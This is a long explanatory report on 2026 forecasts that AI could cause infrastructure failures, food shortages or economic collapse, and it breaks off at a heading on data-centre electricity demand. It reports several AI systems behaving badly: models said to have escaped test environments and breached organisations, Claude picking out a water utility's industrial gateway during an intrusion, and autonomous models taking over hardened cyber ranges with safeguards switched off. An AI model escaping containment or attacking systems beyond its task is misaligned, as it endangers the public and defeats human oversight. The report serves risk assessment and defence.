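# Could AI cause mass food shortages or economic collapse within a few years? The forecasts and how credible they are

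## What exactly is being predicted, and by whom?

In 2026, AI researchers, company executives and investors began to warn that AI could soon damage the systems daily life depends on, or wreck the economy. Most of the warnings concern cyberattacks. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line) can exploit the flaws they find. Critical infrastructure (chiefly power, water, payments, communications, transport and food supply) runs on software, much of it decades old. Other warnings concern the electricity AI uses, the jobs it may take over and the money investors have put into it.

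Public alarm rose sharply in the autumn. In mid-November, a quick succession of failures left Americans unable to access their bank accounts, board flights or read their email. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that the outages were probably unrelated, though the weaknesses behind them might be connected. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, also found a mixture of causes. The government blamed the nationwide grounding of flights on a botched replacement of copper wires with fibre. Bank executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that hurried repairs of flaws discovered by AI had contributed to some of the other failures.

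Real attacks were happening at the same time. *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* (Blakeley, 2026) lists the US Air Force, the CIA, the European Commission and Britain's pensions and benefits department among the autumn's targets. The British department had to disable many of its online services. Shoppers began stocking up before anyone had sorted the accidents from the attacks. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports panic buying, and *Shoppers stocking up on doomsday supplies, but is it really necessary?* (Matarese, 2026) describes nervous customers hurrying to Costco and Sam's Club for survival items.

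The best-known warnings do not forecast the end of the food supply, though anyone following the news that month could have thought experts had predicted it. People use "collapse" both for a bank app that fails for an afternoon and for mass death, so the forecasts need a common scale before anyone can compare them.

### Four degrees of severity

1. An outage of hours or days. A bank's payments stop or a city loses power, and engineers bring the service back before most households run out of anything.
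2. A national disruption of weeks. Payments, communications or power fail over much of a country, continuously or again and again, and people start to live off what they have at home.
3. Economic collapse or a long blackout. A country's output or consumption falls by at least 10%, or a large region goes without power for more than two weeks.
4. Famine or societal breakdown. People die of hunger in large numbers, or the government can no longer keep order or deliver basic supplies over most of the country.

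The 10% threshold comes from economists who study rare disasters. Robert Barro and José Ursúa, who gathered figures for dozens of countries going back to 1870, count a peak-to-trough fall in output of at least 10% as a macroeconomic disaster. American output fell by more than a quarter in the early 1930s, but by only about 4% in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A recession can therefore put millions of people out of work without coming close to economic collapse by this measure.

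Famine also has a stricter meaning than it does in everyday speech. United Nations agencies, governments and charities use a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), and reserve the word for the highest phase. An area reaches that phase only when at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children suffer from acute malnutrition, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a city of a million, that would be 200 deaths a day, roughly eight times the ordinary American death rate.

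A food shortage is much less severe than this. It means that food people normally buy is missing or unaffordable over a wide area for days or longer, and it may not kill anyone. Panic buying can cause one even when farms, lorries and power stations are working normally.

### The warnings, from August to November

In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations might have only months to strengthen their defences, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Companies Warn Critical Infrastructure Has Only Months To Prepare For Cyberattacks* (2026). Readers could easily mistake this estimate of the time left to prepare for a prediction of when a disaster will happen.

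The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that many AI industry insiders believed "a major event will occur in the next six to 12 months", that is, between April and October 2027. Company officials thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet "or even power and water". It might start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, or with a criminal finding an unforeseen use for a model already on the market.

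Much of Curi's article is about politics. Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately thinking through the public revolt they expected on "the day after". Their planners assumed that the Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle because Congress lacked expertise, the economy relied on the construction of AI infrastructure, and no company could recall the many open-weight models, which anyone can download. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing then, but they were hurrying to educate members of Congress so that they could influence the laws politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

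This forecast is hard to pin down because Curi does not name the insiders, say how many "many" is, or define a major event. If a large bank went offline for two days in May 2027, some of the insiders could say they had been right, while a critic could say that nothing much had happened. The article's example of what a single attacker can do is a campaign against South Korean financial firms, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. That is a serious crime, but the article does not report that it stopped any bank from working.

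The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. The original referred to "many insiders", but the headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) attributes the expectation to the companies themselves. OpenAI had told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. The headline of Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) is closer to the original, since Curi does write that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, but it omits OpenAI's reply. Even Lawson (2026), who attacks the whole story in *The Day After 2* as a replay of a thirty-year-old script about "cyber doom", leaves out the "many" and summarises the story as though the event were generally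 expected.

Lawson's main complaint is that journalists following the script he describes treat the scenario as proof of the threat, and serious people's worry as a reason for everyone else to worry. That is a fair criticism of an article that rests almost entirely on what anonymous people believe. But whether those people are wrong depends on what AI-enabled attackers can now do.

A few days after Curi's article, Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive and co-founder of the AI research company Elicit, posted a list of things to have at home for attacks that could take out financial systems, power grids and the internet. He posted it after an attack on the refrigerators of French supermarkets. In the Futurism article *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, Landymore (2026) quotes the first item, "Get a few weeks of spending in cash", and paraphrases the rest: weeks' worth of water and food,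 a battery, a generator and solar panels, a satellite internet terminal and a hand-cranked radio.

The quoted advice gives no date or probability. The full headline, however, describes "AI experts" preparing for "when AI takes out the entire financial system". The article names only one expert, and the headline changes "could" to "when". Two days earlier, Tom's Guide published *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, apparently about the same advice, with "within a year" in its headline.

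Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern machine learning, was more specific about timing. In an interview published by *The Guardian* on 3 November, he compared the recent incidents with AI agents to Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979, and predicted: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." According to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026), he was using the 1986 nuclear disaster as a metaphor for an AI-powered attack on an energy system that "causes a massive brownout".

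A brownout is a drop in voltage or a partial loss of supply, while a blackout is a total loss of power. Landymore's headline mentions only a blackout. The body of the article also merges two of Hinton's examples, so that the brownout seems to bring down the world's financial system "for an extended period". EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026), based on the same interview, describes an attack on a grid and a separate event that takes the financial system offline for a week. Hinton also said "We could recover from it" and hoped that such a shock would make world leaders take notice, which fits badly with the headlines.

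Later in November, Hinton spoke to Channel 4 News in Britain. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he answered that there was "a significant chance of that". This is a far graver claim about a different danger, superintelligent AI, and he gave no date for it. Combining the two interviews could give the impression that he predicted extinction by the end of 2027, but he did not predict that in either.

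Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure before 2028, EconoTimes reported in early November. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90%. But the predicted event is modest, because an attack can succeed completely against a water company's office computers without interrupting the water supply.

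On 22 November, Axios published the broadest of the warnings, *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It drew on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, from people who want AI to speed up to people who want to shut it down. All of them agreed that attacks on business and critical infrastructure would be "constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive over the next 18 months". They said that in 2027 cyber trouble would become like weather, something to live with daily. Horacio Rozanski, who heads the government contractor Booz Allen, called the present disruptions the "fog before the war".

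The leaders were unanimous only that attacks would be frequent and disruptive, not about their scale. VandeHei and Allen write that most of the people at the top of AI and government "expect" at least minor strikes and "fear" far bigger ones. The best case they heard was random outages and small scares, such as a day without bank access or air travel. They also write that their purpose is "neither to forecast nor frighten", though their title, "The reckoning", suggests otherwise. They say the assumptions rest partly on private intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. Two days later, they wrote in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the risks of AI were "a today problem, if not a crisis".

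Readers could also confuse the Axios column with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and transform the world within a decade. The column shares the scenario's name and year, but it is about outages.

Two more people issued warnings before the end of the month. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, told a conference that hackers with AI were outpacing America's outdated systems and that the public would "find out" soon, according to IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Warns AI Hackers Are Outrunning US Defences* (2026). Charles Marino, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, urged households to prepare for interruptions to energy and water, according to EconoTimes' *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber Preparedness* (2026).

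| Who | When (2026) | Outcome | Forecast horizon | Stated probability | Degree of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and 100+ other companies (dpa-AFX) | August | Cyberattacks on unprepared organisations | "Months" left to prepare | None | Unstated |
| AI industry insiders (Curi) | 9 October | Loss of finance, internet, "or even power and water" | 6 to 12 months | None | Outage or worse; length unstated |
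| Andreas Stuhlmüller (Landymore) | October | Loss of finance, power and internet | None in the quoted advice | None | Disruption of weeks, to judge by the supplies |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (EconoTimes) | November | Ransomware with AI-powered malware against UK infrastructure | Before 2028 | "Highly likely" | Unstated |
| Geoffrey Hinton (EconoTimes) | 3 November | A massive brownout; separately, a week without the financial system | This year or next | None | Outage, up to a disruption of a week |
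| Bridgewater, a hedge fund (VandeHei and Allen) | November | An "economically destabilizing attack" | One year | One in three | Unstated |
| 50+ leaders (VandeHei and Allen) | 22 November | Frequent outages, with larger strikes feared | 18 months | None | Outages expected, worse feared |
| Palmer Luckey (IBTimes UK) | November | Attacks that outdated systems cannot stop | "Soon" | None | Outage of days, to judge by the supplies |
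| Charles Marino (EconoTimes) | November | Interruptions of energy and water | None | None | One to two weeks, to judge by the supplies |

Only Bridgewater attached a number to its forecast.

### Who predicts hunger?

Nobody in the table forecasts famine or says outright that large numbers of people will go hungry. Those who mention food talk about keeping a supply at home.

The supplies each person recommends give a rough idea of how serious a disruption they expect. VandeHei and Allen suggest extra cash in case a bank is "down for a day or two". Luckey advises three days of supplies, about what American officials have long told people to keep for storms. Marino suggests up to two weeks, and Stuhlmüller's suggestion of weeks of food and water is the longest of the four. Someone who expected the food system to fail for a year would probably recommend more than three days of food. But these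 amounts are limited evidence, since people give advice that others can follow, and few households could store enough for a famine even if they expected one.

Predictions of mass death from AI mostly involve causes other than food shortages or economic collapse. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) covers the usual ones: a nuclear war that AI helps to start, an engineered disease, and AI systems that act against human wishes. Such predictions are often vague about the steps. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, admitted in the article that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Mass hunger is covered in separate work, such as the engineer Joshua Pearce's account of farming without power, which assumes the electricity has already gone.

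So it is mostly readers and headline writers who have inferred food shortages from forecasts of a failed grid. The inference may be sound, but it needs its own evidence, because a forecast of a week-long power failure doesn't cover how long repairs would take after a worse attack, or what people would eat in the meantime.

### Four ways it could happen

Nearly everything in the table starts with an attack on infrastructure, in which a person or an AI agent finds a flaw and uses it to stop a service. Three other mechanisms don't require an attacker.

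One risk is AI's own demand for electricity. Data centres can add load faster than utilities add power stations and lines, and on a very hot or very cold day a grid without enough spare capacity has to cut some customers off. Another risk is job loss. Hinton warned *The Guardian* about unemployment and widening inequality as well as brownouts. Economists worry about a demand shortfall, in which people who lose their wages spend less, other firms lose customers and the economy produces less than it could. The research firm Citrini built a much-discussed scenario on this idea. The last risk is a crash in AI investment. Kennedy compares the mood around Anthropic's sale of shares with the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, and Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT fellow, told her that buying in felt "like the last plane out of Saigon". She notes that Anthropic has committed to spending $1 trillion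 on infrastructure without yet having made a net profit.

These mechanisms hurt people in different ways. An attack or an overloaded grid interrupts the supply of goods, so even a family with money may find nothing to buy. Mass unemployment or a financial crash leaves people without the money to buy what is in the shops. Governments can replace lost income with payments, at least for a time, but payments won't restart a damaged power station. The mechanisms can also set each other off. One difficulty on the planners' list in Curi is that if politicians reacted to an AI-enabled attack by halting the construction of data centres, they could badly hurt an already fragile economy.

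### What the speakers stand to gain

Almost everyone who issues these warnings has a stake in them. Curi reports that AI companies want a say in the laws that would follow a disaster. Their products also look more powerful if they could bring down a bank. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and that the leading laboratories find them useful for recruiting. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity to the American government, Anduril sells it weapons, and Axios depends on readers. A national cyber agency has more to do, and a better claim on public money, when the threat is large.

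Hinton has a different stake, because he wants AI development to slow down. He has said openly that a shock might persuade leaders to act, so a near date helps his case. A motive for Stuhlmüller is harder to find, since the head of an AI company gains little from telling people that AI may cut off their electricity.

None of this makes the warnings false. The people best placed to know what an unreleased model can do work for the company that built it, and those who see the most intrusions sell protection against them, so excluding every source with a stake in the matter would leave very few. A company with shares to sell and regulators to placate also has strong reasons not to mention disasters its own product might cause, which makes its warnings a little more believable than the same words from a rival. Bridgewater says it is managing money based on its estimate, so it will lose some if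 the estimate is badly wrong.

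## Could AI-enabled attacks shut down power, water or banking?

Finding a software flaw is only a small part of causing a long blackout. The attacker first has to get into a power company's office network, then cross into the computers that run the machinery, which are usually separate, and make them physically stop the supply. The failure then has to spread beyond one company's territory and continue despite engineers' attempts to restore power.

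How much AI raises the chance of a successful attack depends heavily on which steps it makes easier. If an attacker had an even chance at each of the five steps, the whole attack would work about 3% of the time. If AI made only the first step certain, that would rise to about 6%. If AI raised every step to 90%, it would rise to 59%. These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, because real steps aren't independent (a team that can manage the second can probably manage the third) and attackers can try again after a failure.

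### Getting into the office network

AI has changed this step the most. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. It builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in.

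AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time, the builders did not deliberately add a way in. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Despite its name, it does not include a power station. The models started with a network connection but no login, and were told only to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

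AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

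Many headlines used the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which is a different task from breaking into it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

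The test had some major limitations. Automated security software ran on the network, but no person or AI was watching for intruders to remove them, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could stay hidden in a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse this kind of work. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them at the start, so they began roughly where an intruder who had already broken into the network would. Zorz adds that one of Windows' own protections was off and that the machines lacked the latest security updates.

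Other gaps in the test could have made the models look weaker than they are. The network had no cloud services or real employees, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI did not try larger budgets, better supporting software or a skilled human helper. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. That seems right for this first step. A model can now work its way through a carefully built network for less than a security consultant charges for a day, if nobody is defending it.

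*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, suggests that this is not limited to simulated networks. Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the hardest category. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two further models that exceeded even the faster trend.

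### From the office to the control room

Power stations, pumps and pipelines run on operational technology, the computers that open valves and throw switches. These computers are often decades old and built by specialist firms, and companies try to isolate them from the office network.

There is one well-documented case of an attacker trying to cross that wall with AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility that serves Monterrey, a metropolitan area of about five million people. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security firm Dragos, reconstructs the intrusion from more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts.

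The attacker had shown no interest in water. While mapping the office network, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the industrial systems, rated it a valuable target and tried to get past its ordinary login page by guessing passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the controls. So AI supplied the knowledge that this attacker lacked and cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, but it used only known techniques.

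Dragos concluded that AI did not yet give attackers any new abilities against industrial equipment. The company sells protection for such equipment, so it has an incentive to overstate the threat, which makes this conclusion more convincing. But the conclusion is based on the models of early 2026, and AI capabilities were already improving. AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network and failed. AISI reported that a newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts a few weeks later. That network had no defenders either. Zero Energy has no industrial section, so the December result is not evidence about attacks on industrial equipment.

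Attackers can sometimes halt infrastructure without breaking into the systems that control it. In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline because it could not tell how far the intruders had got. It stayed shut for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of petrol. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

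### Making something physical happen

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three regional power companies in Ukraine and switched off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours, until engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches themselves. The hackers, whom American and Ukrainian officials link to Russia, had spent months inside the companies' computer systems. They also ruined some of the control equipment, and the companies had to run parts of their grids by hand for months.

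A year later, Russian hackers attacked a transmission station near Kyiv with malware that could operate the switches by itself. They cut about a fifth of the city's power supply for about an hour. The security analyst Joe Slowik concluded in 2019 that they had intended to do far more harm. They had also tried to disable the devices that protect the equipment, so that engineers would damage it as they restored power, but that part of the malware didn't work.

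Attackers would do more lasting damage by destroying equipment than by switching it off, which engineers can reverse in hours. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands, and the Stuxnet malware later destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. But the builders of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. AI can do work that used to take rare specialists, such as reading the manuals, explaining an unfamiliar controller and writing the code. It can't tell an attacker for certain how a particular turbine will behave, and an attacker without a similar turbine can't test the attack first. A guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI argues that if both sides have similar AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage passes to whoever has the human skills that are still needed, such as running operations against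 physical systems.

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heating plant that serves almost 500,000 customers. They permanently damaged controllers, and operators could no longer monitor the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity and the heat stayed on. Polish officials again suspected Russia.

Smaller utilities have fared worse. In January 2024, an attack on the heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for nearly two days. A month earlier, hackers disabled the pump controls of a rural water scheme in the west of Ireland, cutting off about 160 households for two days. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and left it open for four hours, though nobody was hurt. None of these attacks is known to have needed advanced AI. Weak passwords and exposed equipment were enough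 for some of them, and AI agents that search for such weaknesses day and night will find more.

### Spreading across a region

A grid can normally lose its largest power station without customers losing power, because operators keep enough in reserve to replace it. To cause the regional collapse that officials mean by a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attacker would therefore have to disable a lot of equipment at once or strike when the grid is already strained.

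On 28 April 2025, voltage rose too high in parts of the Spanish grid. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Within seconds, Spain had lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, and more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal had no electricity. Investigators found no cyberattack. The blackout can support either side of the argument. It showed that an accident can bring down a whole grid, so an attacker who understood the grid and picked the right hour might need to disable less than the peak load suggests. But it also showed that two countries can lose power completely without the blackout lasting long.

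AI could remove the shortage of skilled people that limits these attacks. The hackers of 2015 spent months preparing to attack three companies. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, 1,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, a small sum for a state or a large criminal gang. But that covers only the first step. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities with different equipment and layouts, and a method that opens the switches at one may not work at another.

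The obvious way to get around that variety is to attack software that many organizations share. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. This attack, NotPetya, spread within hours to companies worldwide and wiped their computers. The shipping firm Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Yet NotPetya caused no large blackout, even in Ukraine, where it hit power companies as well as banks. It spread so widely because it attacked ordinary office computers, which are much the same everywhere.

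In January 2026, Caracas lost power as American forces came to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American officials told *The New York Times* that a cyberattack had caused the outage. Most residents lost power for minutes, but some near a military base lost it for up to 36 hours. The Americans apparently wanted the power to come back, so the case doesn't show how long a less careful attacker could keep a city without power.

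### Getting the power back

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with a few that don't, mainly hydroelectric plants and some gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. Each of these feeds a small "island" of lines. They add customers in small blocks, because generation has to match demand at every moment or the island can shut down again. They also use the island's power to start larger stations, and they connect synchronized islands to each other.

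France and Morocco sent power to Spain within the first hour. Engineers restored the grid inwards from those connections, while hydroelectric plants re-energised separate sections elsewhere. Portugal had its transmission grid back shortly after midnight, about twelve hours after the collapse, and Spain had its grid back at about four in the morning, after about fifteen and a half hours. Officials linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes. The Spanish employers' federation estimated the cost at €1.6 billion.

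The restart went quickly partly because nothing important had broken and the engineers could trust their instruments. To cause a longer outage, an attacker would have to take away at least one of those advantages. Intruders who stayed in the control systems could switch things off again or show the operators false readings. Engineers can respond by disconnecting the computers and working by hand, as the Ukrainians did, but that is harder on a modern grid with fewer staff. Destroying large transformers would be worse, because manufacturers often take two to four years to deliver one and utilities keep few spares.

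An attacker would need to destroy a lot of transformers, however. Russia tried to destroy Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones, and in the spring of 2024 it knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity in around three months. The result was rolling power cuts rather than a permanent national blackout. Malware seems unlikely to do more damage than that, and AI does not obviously help an attacker destroy equipment on this scale. A chatbot that explains how a transformer fails does not make it easier to break 50 of them on the same night, and it may also help repair crews.

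### Banks are easier to stop

Banking doesn't depend on industrial machinery, so an attacker can skip the hardest steps of an attack on power or water. An attack on banks could fulfill Bridgewater's forecast of an "economically destabilizing attack" without causing a power outage.

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a pro-Israel group called Predatory Sparrow attacked Bank Sepah, one of Iran's largest banks, and said it had destroyed the bank's data. Customers had trouble reaching their accounts for days. Two weeks later, thieves in Brazil got into the systems of a company that connects smaller banks to Pix, the national instant payment system, and stole well over $100 million from the banks' reserves. One of the company's employees had sold them his login for less than $3,000. The central bank briefly cut the company off, which stopped Pix payments at some of the banks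 it served, but the rest of Pix kept working.

Neither attack disabled the whole financial system. To cause Hinton's week without a financial system, attackers would have to disable shared parts, such as card networks and the systems banks use to settle with each other, or a great many banks at once. They would also have to corrupt the backups, because many American banks keep a separate daily copy of customers' accounts so that they can recover from such an attack. Secretly changing the records for weeks would be more dangerous than deleting them, because the copies would be wrong too.

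| Attack | People affected | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | No public estimate |
| Kyiv's grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's supply | About 1 hour | No public estimate |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies in dozens of countries | Days to weeks | About $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Drivers on the US East Coast | About 5 days | $4.4 million ransom, plus lost business |
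| Bank Sepah, Iran, June 2025 | The bank's customers | Days | No public estimate |
| Brazilian payments, mid-2025 | Several banks and their customers | About a day | Over $100 million stolen |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Nobody lost power or heat | None | Damaged controllers at about 30 sites |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Much of the city | Minutes, up to 36 hours in places | No public estimate |
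| Monterrey's water utility, January 2026 | Nobody lost water | None | Stolen data |

Publicly known cyberattacks have caused power cuts lasting hours or days, but no long blackouts. NotPetya was by far the most expensive attack, though it barely affected the physical supply.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Banks, insurers and security firms, as well as AI companies, signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the open letter of 27 August 2026 published by OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The signatories name hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims of AI-enabled attacks. But they also describe a "defenders' window", in which the companies with the strongest models can let defenders use them first to repair old flaws before attackers have anything as good.

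How long that window lasts depends on how soon others catch up. The better of the downloadable models AISI tested trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in November 2026, so anyone might be able to download an equally capable model between March and June 2027, and users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. This gives some support to the insiders who expect a major event between April and October 2027, because many more people may well be able to attempt an attack around then.

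A fix only helps once people install it. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An office can do that, but a water plant that runs day and night has to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix, and the maker of a 25-year-old controller may no longer exist to write one.

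Rushing to fix security flaws can also cause outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and interrupting banks and hospitals around the world, without any attack. Bank executives and American intelligence officials blamed some of the outages of November 2026 on rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found. So AI can cause an outage by finding flaws faster than engineers can safely fix them. These failures tend to be short, because the people who installed the bad update know what they changed and can undo it.

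Optimists think defenders will still have the advantage in the end. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that software is insecure because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to fix bugs, and because places like hospitals and city halls cannot afford staff to install updates and watch the network. AI makes both kinds of work cheap. Attackers may gain at first because they adopt new tools sooner, but the author expects defenders to gain more over time.

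Some evidence supports this. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had hidden in widely used programs, and repaired 43 of them. The average task cost about $152, close to the price of breaking into Zero Energy. In a two-week exercise, AISI used AI to search a copy of its research platform for flaws and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

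Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code does exactly what its specification requires. Programmers write the proof, and a computer checks it. In one DARPA project, professional hackers who already had access to part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls, because a verified program called seL4 kept the two apart. Verifying seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years, so hardly anyone else verified software this way. AI models that write such proofs well could reduce the work enough to make verification practical for the software that runs a grid.

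But a proof about code doesn't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. The criminals got into Colonial Pipeline through an old remote-access account, and the Brazilian thieves bought their login. In Monterrey, the AI tried to guess one. Automated repair would not have prevented any of these, though the round-the-clock AI security staff described in the blog might have. The organisations that most need that help are the least likely to have it soon. The defenders' case is strong for a large bank or a cloud company, but much weaker, over the next year or two, for a small town's waterworks.

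### Who would do it?

States are best equipped to carry out such attacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* cites a lecture by Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said his agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believes states were behind about three-quarters of them. A state can employ grid engineers, buy a turbine to practise on and wait for years. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

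Volt Typhoon had that access well before Mythos or Astra existed, and no known blackout followed. A government that cut off another country's power for weeks would risk a war, so it has little reason to try unless it is already at war or expects to be. For the strongest states, the danger depends more on politics than on what AI can do. AI may make more of a difference to weaker states, which have had the motive for such attacks but lacked the engineers to carry them out.

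Ransomware gangs want money, and a victim, whether a pipeline or a food company, has to stay in business to pay. After the Colonial shutdown, DarkSide said it had not meant to cause trouble for society, and it soon disbanded. But the NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI will give a wider range of people the means to break in, and some of them will be careless or enjoy causing damage. They are most likely to cause a serious outage as DarkSide did, by frightening a company into shutting itself down.

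The newest possibility is an attack by an AI agent acting on its own. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that, by the time of the open letter, AI models had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An escaped agent could have the abilities of an unreleased model with no safeguards, which is close to what AISI tested. It could cause a blackout without intending to. In Monterrey, Claude picked out the industrial gateway because its instructions were broad and the server looked important.

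An agent like that might do harm by accident, since old industrial equipment can fail when an outsider merely probes it. A US government guide to industrial security describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the pipeline controls and froze the controls, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

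## Could AI's own demand for electricity cause blackouts?

AI data centres can upset the balance between electricity generation and demand in two ways. Their demand can exceed what power stations can supply, which leaves too little electricity, or they can disconnect from the grid together within seconds, which leaves too much.

### How much is spare

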